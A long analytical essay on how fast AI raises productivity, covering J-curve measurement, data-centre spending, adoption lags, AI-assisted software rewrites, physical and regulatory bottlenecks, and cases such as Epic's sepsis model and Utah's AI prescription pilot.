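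But the J-curve theory requires firms to be making uncounted investments. By its formula, to hide half a percentage point of growth a year, uncounted investment would have to rise each year by at least half a percent of GDP, or about $170 billion in today's American economy. That is like moving another one in every 200 workers from ordinary production to redesign and training each year. According to Census Bureau figures for winter 2025–26, only about one business in fifteen had changed anything to use AI. Some of these are large employers, so total investment could still be substantial. But a firm that has changed nothing has built little uncounted capital, so the J-curve is a poor explanation for its lack of results.

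The theory has also failed to explain slow productivity growth in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. Bounfour and colleagues applied the share-price method to listed companies in those countries and the United States from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated American TFP growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, mostly because of software. The understatement was much smaller in the other four countries, although their productivity growth had also been weak. The differences between countries are rough, because Bounfour and colleagues replaced implausibly low national estimates with the five-country average.

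Their American results show only the first half of the J-curve. Official figures understated growth for almost the whole period, and by 2020 they had not yet begun to overstate it, as the theory predicts they eventually will. Bounfour and colleagues interpret the faster growth of American productivity since then as a sign that the overstatement has begun. Faster growth is consistent with the theory, but it could also have other causes.

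The strongest evidence against the J-curve explanation would be hidden investment that levelled off with no later recovery in measured productivity. If surveys showed that firms' spending on AI training and redesign had stopped growing by 2030, and TFP growth in the following years was no better than in the 2010s, the hidden assets would have been worth much less than they cost. Researchers could get an answer sooner by comparing firms. If the J-curve explains the early losses of firms that spent heavily on reorganising, those firms should eventually overtake similar firms that did not.

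### How much of the recent pickup comes from AI

Syverson calculates that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted a decade, income per person would be about 7 percent higher than at the old rate. The increase is large but not exceptional, since productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004.

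AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration, because firms were still investing little in it in mid-2022 and ChatGPT did not come out until that November. But Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which Syverson considers a possible cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. Carollo and colleagues still think large and lasting effects are likely later.

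*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the United States was moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase". One strong year cannot establish that shift, because almost anything that makes output rise faster than hours could produce such growth.

Comparing industries is a better way to look for AI's influence. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the employment-weighted share of its firms that used AI. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers used AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson admits that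 dropping an inconvenient sector is "thin statistical ice". *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City study, also found faster productivity growth in industries that used more AI. But AI use explained little of the national improvement, most of which came from a small group of industries.

An article by 冯 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quotes Furman as saying that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity has grown about 0.6 points a year faster since then than before, or roughly four points altogether, so AI would account for about an eighth of the improvement. Furman's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible given the survey evidence. Bick and colleagues estimated that AI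 saved 2.2 percent of work hours in spring 2026. If people had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have risen by more than four times Furman's figure, but the Danish evidence suggests that much of the saved time goes elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether the pickup reflects greater efficiency. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series that also adjusts for how hard firms run their equipment, so extra output from running machines through the night to meet a rush of orders does not count as technical progress. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a fund manager's commentary from 2026, reports that this series suggests productivity has been slowing, although output per hour rose by 2.9 percent in the year to the first quarter. The economist Ilian Mihov, also quoted in the Yicai article, calculates that TFP did not drive the gains of 2024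 and 2025 and has since been falling. Syverson, looking at the whole period since 2022, says that TFP accelerated along with output per hour. All three could be right if efficiency improved early in that period and has stalled since. That pattern would be hard to attribute to a technology whose use has kept growing.

### Growth from building data centres

AI has a much clearer effect on spending. By Furman's figures, Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, about 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computing and communications equipment inside them. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that spending will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which would make the boom larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

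Very little of this shows up as higher GDP, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company imports $10 million of servers, investment rises by $10 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP does not change. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, and he assumed three quarters of the extra spending went to imports.

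| | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre boom | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data-centre boom and the rise in share prices | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

Higher share prices make people feel richer, so they spend more. The extra demand leads the central bank in the model to raise interest rates, which discourages house building and other investment. In *What If?*, Furman warns that this model tends to show small responses and that other models would give different results.

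These estimates cover only demand, so they leave out any gains firms make by using AI and any capacity the new data centres add to the economy. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The spending boom is also too small to explain the faster growth in output per hour. GSFM argues that AI investment has raised GDP while requiring few workers, which makes productivity look better than it is. But if data centres have raised GDP by 0.3 percent and employment by about 0.1 percent in roughly two years, they have added only about 0.1 points a year to growth in output per worker. Including the stock market's effect raises this only slightly. Growth in output per hour has picked up by about 0.7 points a year, and the pickup began two years before the boom.

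A third effect, between building data centres and using AI, comes from selling AI models. According to Carollo and colleagues, the companies that make these models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Their sales do not prove that customers benefit. If a bank pays $1 million for AI and produces no more than before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the bank's falls by the same amount.

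AI has affected prices sooner than productivity. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI companies has been pushing prices up for two years and is now making consumer electronics more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find the effect large enough to raise overall inflation. So far, most Americans who do not use AI are more likely to have noticed its effect on laptop prices than on what their employer can produce.

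### What the end of the lag would look like

A demand boom and a real gain in productivity can both raise growth for a year or two, but they should look different in more detailed statistics.

| Statistic | If data-centre spending is the main cause | If the use of AI is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Grows faster only while spending is rising | Grows faster for many years |
| TFP, adjusted for how hard firms work their equipment | Changes little | Rises clearly |
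| Industries that improve | Mainly those that build and equip data centres | Heavy users of AI first, then most others |
| After spending falls | Much of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |

A fall in data-centre spending would be the most informative of these. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. If output per hour kept growing at well over 2 percent after that, AI use would be a much more convincing explanation for the growth than it is today.

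Syverson estimates that earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or two. Added to the rate of the 2010s, that would bring growth to 2.5 to 3 percent a year. Furman expects about 2.5 percent and rejects the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley imagine. Baily and colleagues note that the boost from an ordinary invention fades once everyone has it, while a general-purpose technology keeps renewing the boost. The first few years of faster growth would therefore look the same in either case.

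National productivity figures will probably be slow to show that the lag has ended. If productivity growth rose from 2.2 to 2.5 percent a year, output per hour after three years would be less than 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the pandemic caused much larger swings. Surveys of firms should show it sooner. Only a small share of businesses using AI have built new workflows, and if factory electrification is a guide, that share has to rise a long way before national productivity does. Measured growth could even weaken in the meantime, as more people spend their working hours on reorganisation that isn't counted as output.

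## Which steps of adoption automated decisions could shorten

Automated decisions could most directly shorten the learning, deciding and reorganising steps of adoption, which consist mostly of thinking, talking and writing. AI systems can do a growing share of that work. Building equipment and winning approval involve decisions too, but they also face physical and legal limits.

### Learning

Iowa farmers learned about hybrid corn from salesmen, neighbours and their own trials. Office workers learn about AI in much the same way, and firms that want to adopt it quickly hire someone who has already used it. AI systems could reduce how much people need to learn by explaining how to use them, accepting instructions in ordinary language and choosing their own settings.

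Choosing settings for people can greatly increase their use of a technology. OpenAI's "thinking" models work through a problem before they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which came with software that picked the model automatically, so users did not have to learn anything new.

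AI can also help beginners learn a job. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant raised the output of new and less skilled agents by 34 percent and did little for the most experienced, according to a Brookings essay. The essay also warns that AI may remove the conditions in which people become experts. If so, firms could later lack people who know the work well enough to redesign it.

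Firms also have to learn where a technology is useful. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people passed this knowledge on to startups, but an AI adviser could in principle give it to any firm that asked.

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system has to learn about the workplace it is used in, and this has been harder than teaching people to use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that one could easily train a model to do this. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it would not be worth building a separate training programme for every small task of this kind, whereas a human assistant would learn it from a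 little feedback.

For now, AI companies send people to do some of this fitting. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI's engineers work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

If AI systems could learn on the job as people do, each copy could share what it learned with the others. Every electrician of the 1880s and 1890s had to learn the trade separately. If one copy of an AI system learned to plan the wiring of a mill, the others could have the skill as soon as the system's maker updated them. Patel describes a future in which copies do different jobs and a central model regularly absorbs their experience. He expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a great deal, while the millionth would probably see little new.

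Firms may also refuse to let their suppliers pool this knowledge, because some of it gives them an advantage over competitors. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, lists trade secrets, privacy and security among the limits on what developers can use for training.

### Deciding

Before adopting a technology, a firm compares costs, runs a trial, chooses a supplier and gets approval from whoever controls the budget. Software could do most of this continuously, checking prices every day and proposing a purchase as soon as it would be profitable.

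Faster decisions do not always lead to earlier adoption. The owner of a large steam engine in good condition in 1891 had sound reasons to keep it, and a perfect adviser would have told him to wait. Automated decisions can remove delays caused by ignorance, neglect or slow committees, but not delays where waiting is the better choice.

The closest precedent comes from American factories whose managers began to rely on data instead of experience and intuition. In *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making* (2016), Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran used Census Bureau surveys to show that the share of manufacturing plants doing so rose from 11 percent in 2005 to 30 percent in 2010. Adoption was more common in large plants and in plants with more information technology and better-educated workers. In a companion paper, *Data in Action*, they found that later adopters produced about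 3 percent more value from the same inputs than non-adopters.

Brynjolfsson and McElheran call this adoption rapid, and it was for a management practice. But if it had continued along a logistic curve until it reached every plant, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would have taken about 18 years, close to the median of 17 years for the digital technologies in Greene and colleagues' data. Managers could consult data without rebuilding their plants, so habits, skills and missing computer systems seem to have been enough to slow adoption this much. Because managers still made the decisions themselves, the case cannot show how fast firms would adopt software that decided for them.

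Individuals can sometimes adopt a technology without waiting for their employer to decide. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of diffusion. A hospital holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff before it installs software to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of those steps. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

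Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey with very different results. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The survey separates diagnosis from chores such as transcribing notes, so it is probably the better guide to how often AI influenced doctors' judgement at the time. Consulting a chatbot privately also doesn't change the hospital's procedures.

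AI may even increase the number of adoption decisions people face. Households that bought dial-up internet in the 1990s had often practised using it at work or at a friend's house while prices fell. AI companies can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people at once, and each user then has to decide whether it is worth using for a particular task. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why AI seems to spread faster than it does. Automatic recommendations could make some of these choices for users, but an AI company has an interest in recommending its own product.

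### Reorganising

To reorganise, a firm has to work out who does what, rewrite its procedures and software, retrain its staff and change who may approve what. AI systems have made the most progress with software, and in 2026 two companies used them to rewrite very large programs.

Bun is a tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) ("Bun has completed its move from Zig to Rust"), a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, summarises Sumner's figures. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, with one agent writing code, two looking for mistakes and another making corrections. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimated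 that three developers would have needed about a year.

The new code passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms before the team merged it into the main version on 14 May. Developers later found 19 faults that the old version did not have, and the team says it has fixed them. Sumner has an interest in the project's success. He discloses in Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of Claude for much of the rewrite.

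Releasing the program took much longer than writing it. Bun's last stable version in the old language came out on 12 May, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026). Sumner said the next would follow on 7 July. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists several later promises, and on 17 August Sumner was still telling users to expect it the next day. Some of the delay may have come from other work, since the team said the new version would also fix more than 3,000 issues. But AI agents were also proposing changes faster than the team dealt with them. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July.

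By 17 August the project had taken 106 days. The translation was about 33 times as fast as Sumner's estimate for human developers, but the whole project was at most about three and a half times as fast, or a little over four times if his estimate left out the time needed to prepare a release.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, did a similar job more gradually. It rewrote the program that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks. GitHub made the changes in 128 batches, which would average more than 6,000 lines each, with human review and automated tests, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

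Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that headlines credited GitHub's rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) says the engineer had a team behind him and estimated that such a job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, GitHub's 14.5-week rewrite was roughly 3.5 to 7 times as fast. Bun's code took only 11 days to write, but Bun needed at least 15 weeks to reach a stable release.

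These projects matter for diffusion because old software that still works can delay adoption, just as old steam engines did. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. If banks and hospitals could replace their old systems as cheaply, they would have one less reason to put off other changes.

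Most reorganisations are harder to automate than these two. Bun and GitHub already had tests that could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. A hospital has no comparable test for whether a new division of work between nurses and doctors will succeed. One company also controlled each software project, and users did not have to change how they worked.

Many changes also require several organisations to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish such changes from individual learning, which is slow but fairly predictable. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. An AI system might design a replacement in a week, but the organisations would still have to agree on who should pay for it and when everyone should switch.

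### The case for speed

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide to human-level AI. In a passage that Patel quotes, he says human-level AI will be able to do whatever lets skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. An immigrant engineer takes a vacant job and asks her colleagues about anything she doesn't understand, so the factory doesn't have to be redesigned around her.

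Patel thinks AI workers would be even easier to take on than people. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is risky because employers cannot easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm that was happy with one AI worker could start another copy of it.

Patel concluded from this in December 2025 that uptake was slow because AI models lacked necessary abilities. He called the usual explanation, that technology takes a long time to diffuse, "cope". Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would gladly spend trillions on AI that could replace them. He thought they were spending far less because the models could not learn on the job and so could not do most jobs. He expected AI to be able to fully automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs in the next decade or two.

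Patel has since shortened that forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

The main reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. It could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and in 2026 it solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can measure whether a new method works. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier.

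Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still attributes slow uptake to the limits of current AI. He says it is still worse than people at almost everything and is less useful because it lacks basic learning abilities. But he now expects AI researchers, increasingly AI systems themselves, to solve the learning problem much sooner.

Byrnes's comparison makes an important point, but "immediately" is too strong. Skilled immigrants may have to wait for visas, improve their language or requalify for a profession they have practised for years. They also arrive in an economy whose contracts, licences and courts were made for people. A hospital knows who is responsible if a foreign surgeon makes a mistake, but it may not know if an AI system makes one.

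AI that fills an existing job leaves the organisation as it was, as the first electric motors did in the mills. But wages are a much larger share of most firms' costs than power was of a mill's, so AI that could fill whole jobs cheaply might bring large gains even before firms reorganised.

### The case for delay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades even if AI improves quickly. In an interview published by O'Reilly, Narayanan says adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new ways of doing business. Better models do not automatically speed up either.

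One obstacle is tacit knowledge, the things people know but have never written down. *Lab vs. Life* quotes an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as saying that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations". Reading every file in a company would not reveal why one customer always gets an exception, or which written rule everybody ignores. A human newcomer learns such things by working there for months. AI might learn them the same way, but it would then need the same access to colleagues and some of the same time.

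Another obstacle is that few people in an organisation can change it alone. The manager who sees a bottleneck may not control the budget, and the department that would have to change may gain nothing from it. Staff can also refuse to cooperate. The economist Tyler Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) includes people who hate AI among the obstacles, and cites meetings of a university's Faculty Senate as a reason to doubt that change will be rapid.

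Cowen also argues that as efficient industries make their products cheaper, less efficient ones become a larger share of the economy. Governments run or subsidise many of these industries, and he doubts that these industries will adopt AI quickly or use it well. He also argues that the weakest step limits production, much as a basketball team's worst defender lets the other side keep scoring. If AI does four of five steps perfectly and a person does the fifth badly, the result is still bad, and a better AI model makes little difference. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he still thought an economy with AI would feel fairly normal to most Americans.

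The basketball argument depends on the person staying in the team. If people became the weakest part of a process, firms would have a growing incentive to remove them. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble startups or countries with little regulation could adopt AI first and outcompete everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. They also think regulation should reinforce this, so their forecast of slow change is partly a recommendation.

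In late 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took AI's potential more seriously than they had in their first essay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close it is to automating AI research. They still think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

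They also criticise people who name a bottleneck without asking whether it can be eased. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for instance, they want to know whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster. On this view, the lag could be shorter than history suggests because some slow steps could be sped up.

### What the evidence says about the disagreement

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. In November 2025, the camp that wrote it published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would spread gradually until it could learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such AI within ten years, the change would not resemble those brought by earlier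 technologies.

The two groups still disagree about how AI would reach that level. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience in real workplaces, so slow adoption would also slow its development. The *AI 2027* group thinks it could happen mostly inside AI companies. Both groups thought AI would probably not make scientific discoveries independently by early 2029, but recent results in mathematics have made that look far too cautious.

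The missing abilities that Patel points to explain only part of AI's slow uptake. Knowledge, habits and management also slow the use of AI that already works, so people with the same AI use it to different degrees. The use of thinking models jumped when software began choosing the model, and startups found more uses for AI after learning what others did with it. In Denmark, workers used chatbots much more where their employers encouraged it.

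These examples do not refute Patel's larger claim, because they involve tools that people have to find uses for. An AI system that could find its own uses and learn the details of each job would remove much of that work. Nobody has yet observed how firms would respond to such a system.

The fastest adoption so far has taken place inside AI companies. If Anthropic's measure is accurate, the share of its research led by Claude rose at least 26-fold in half a year. Anthropic also put the new version of Bun into its coding product while other users were waiting for a stable release. A company that makes AI, owns the software and employs enthusiastic experts faces few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Adoption can be this fast without those obstacles, but a hospital or an old manufacturer cannot remove them just by buying the same model.

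### How much shorter the lag could be

A simple formula shows what faster decisions could achieve. Suppose a technology would normally take 30 years to raise productivity. Let f be the share of that time that goes to decision work, including learning and planning the reorganisation, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that work. If the steps follow one another, the new lag in years is

30 × (1 − f + f/s).

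Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. If decision work takes up half of a 30-year lag and AI does it ten times as fast, those 15 years shrink to 1.5. The other 15 years stay the same, so the total lag falls to 16.5 years. Even if decisions were instant, the lag would still be 15 years.

| Share of the lag that is decision work | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
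| 25% | 26.3 years | 23.3 years | 22.5 years |
| 50% | 22.5 years | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 75% | 18.8 years | 9.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 90% | 16.5 years | 5.7 years | 3 years |

Once decisions are ten times as fast, automating a wider range of them saves more time than speeding up the same ones further. With f at 50 percent, going from ten to a hundred times as fast saves another 1.4 years, while raising f to 60 percent and keeping decisions ten times as fast saves 2.7 years.

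Nobody has measured f for any technology in the historical cases, and it is hard to define. When factories electrified, inventing unit drive and designing new machine tools were largely decision work, but building power stations was not. Waiting for a steam engine to wear out was a decision in one sense, but faster thinking would not have shortened the wait.

The formula also assumes that decisions and other work don't overlap. Suppose firms spend 5 years on decisions before they can start building, and then 25 years building, with another 10 years of decisions during that time. Decisions again take 15 years of a 30-year lag, but only the first 5 years delay the building. Making all the decisions ten times as fast cuts those 5 years to 6 months and leaves the 25 years of building, so the lag falls to 25.5 years instead of 16.5. The right value of f is therefore the share of the lag during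 which all other work is waiting for a decision, which here is one sixth.

Speeding up one kind of work can also turn another into the bottleneck. If 30 years of decisions run alongside 20 years of construction, the lag is 30 years. Making the decisions ten times as fast would cut them to 3 years, but the lag would fall only to 20 years because the construction would still take that long.

Overlapping decisions with other work can also save time, even if no one decides faster. If 15 years of decisions normally come before 15 years of other work, doing both at once would cut the lag from 30 years to 15. AI could make this easier by revising plans with little effort when they turn out to be wrong, so firms could risk starting earlier. GitHub did something similar on a small scale when it replaced its software in stages while still releasing new versions. But the savings from overlap and from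 faster decisions cannot be added together, because both save time from the same 15 years of decisions.

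## Evidence on steps set by factories, supply chains, rules and trust

Even if software made every decision instantly, builders would still have to put up factories, patients in a drug trial would still need time to recover or fall ill, and a town could still vote against a new data centre. Some of these delays are set by physics or biology, some come from rules, and some would shrink if people spent more on the work or gave it priority.

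### Chip plants, power lines and data centres

In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University studied chip plants built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, with Japanese plants averaging 584 days and American ones 736. In the United States, the average rose from about 1.8 years in the 1990s to 2.5 years in the 2010s. Newer plants are more complicated, which accounts for some of the increase, but the gap between countries suggests that rules and building practices matter too.

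Even well-funded factories can take years to start producing. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, partly because a shortage of workers who could install the equipment delayed it. Demand for some data-centre goods may also exceed production capacity for a time, according to Carollo and colleagues.

A data centre takes two to three years to build and start up, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI got a large data centre in Memphis running 122 days after starting work in 2024 by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Neighbours complained about the turbines' exhaust.

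Permitting a power line can take far longer than building it. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008. Construction began in 2023, with completion planned for 2026. Halving the construction time would have saved about a year and a half, while halving the 15 years before it would have saved more than seven. AI could help with part of that earlier period by drafting environmental assessments and comparing routes. But better paperwork would not have resolved the dispute over a missile range that the developers had to settle with the military, or the objections of Native American tribes, who went to court to keep the line out of a valley they consider sacred.

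### Robots in factories

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). The number in use rose 9 percent to 5 million, which implies that about three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones.

Factories worldwide have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, while South Korea's have 1,066. Matching South Korea's level worldwide would take about 30 million more robots, ignoring replacements. Installing them would take 50 years at the 2025 rate, about 17 years if annual installations kept growing by 11 percent a year, or less than five years if they doubled every year. The industry expects growth far slower than doubling, with a 2025 forecast in I-Connect007's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* putting annual installations above 700,000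 by 2028.

Most industrial robots do one job in a workspace that engineers have arranged for them. A capable humanoid robot could use the same tools, stairs and workbenches as people, so a firm would have less to rebuild. Output is still small. Makers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026), and the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and projects over 50,000 for the full year.

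More than 60 percent of those 22,000 went into entertainment, research or collecting data to train other robots. Only 13 percent, or about 2,900, were for manufacturing. Factories install about a hundred times that number of ordinary industrial robots in six months. Making more humanoids will not be enough if they cannot do the work, and progress will depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). Language models learned from existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of how hands handle objects.

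### American aircraft production, 1939–1944

The United States made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output doubled about every nine months. The wartime expansion is a good test of how fast industry can convert when neither money nor authority is scarce. The government paid for many of the plants, rationed metals and stopped the production of civilian cars in early 1942. At its peak, the war took about 40 percent of national output. Data centres and their equipment now take about 2.5 percent, according to Furman's figures.

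A single large plant still took three years to reach full speed. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory near Detroit in spring 1941, and The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates the factory's success to 1944. That April, workers made 453 bombers in 468 hours. The first bomber of this type had already flown in 1939, but Ford spent much of the time adapting car-making methods to aircraft and needed more help from aircraft makers than it had expected.

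The hundredfold rise in warplane production exaggerates what a country could do today, because it started from a very small industry in an economy that still had idle workers and factories after the Depression. Shipments of humanoid robots are growing even faster, also from a very low base. Willow Run is probably a better guide to how long a big new factory takes, and it suggests a wait of about three years even with unlimited money and wartime powers.

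### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that advanced AI could make physical industry grow far faster than it ever has. At first, AI would instruct human workers, so that people with little training could do skilled jobs. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. Production would get cheaper with experience, so later copies would take less time. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

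How fast the system grows depends on how much equipment it produces relative to its own size. Suppose it is worth $100 billion, makes $80 billion of new equipment a year and loses $10 billion a year to wear. If it reinvests everything, it grows by 70 percent a year and doubles in about 16 months. If half of the new equipment goes to consumers, growth falls to 30 percent a year and doubling takes more than two and a half years.

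A missing part can slow growth much more. If every robot needs a gearbox that only human specialists can make, and they can make only 10 percent more each year, robot production will soon be growing by 10 percent a year too. Davidson and Hadshar's forecast therefore requires AI and robots to take over, or design around, nearly every step in a very long supply chain. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls this infrastructure "almost invisible and unimaginably complex". It predicts that AI will greatly expand production, but not by humanoids simply replacing people in factories.

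Natural resources are another limit, which Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* alongside the case for an economy that doubles every week. They also consider whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. This is plausible if the remaining obstacles are permits and local opposition.

The world's stock of industrial robots is on course to double in about eight years, so doubling every year would be far faster than the current pace. The wartime record shows that one industry can grow that fast for a few years when a government diverts resources to it from the rest of the economy, but not that every industry could do so at once.

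### Epic's sepsis tool

Rules also slow adoption, and the case of a hospital tool from the software company Epic is a good reason to have some of them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the tool, which was meant to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis. Epic had reported a 76 to 83 percent chance that the tool would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, a common measure of such tools. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

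In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the tool on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool scored 63 percent. At the alert setting they studied, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

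One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. In old records, an antibiotic order is an excellent sign of sepsis, but a warning is of little use once the doctor has ordered the drug. The maker's tests could not expose the problem because they used the same kind of records. A more intelligent model might avoid this mistake, but a hospital would still have to try it on its own patients to find out.

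### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying to gather such evidence while patients are already using AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first prescribing pilot, run by Doctronic. Since January 2026, patients have been able to pay $4 to have the company's AI renew any of about 190 medicines. Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI handles requests without a doctor unless its rules require one.

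Doctronic received 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, but the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. A more positive presentation by the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the system was generally too cautious.

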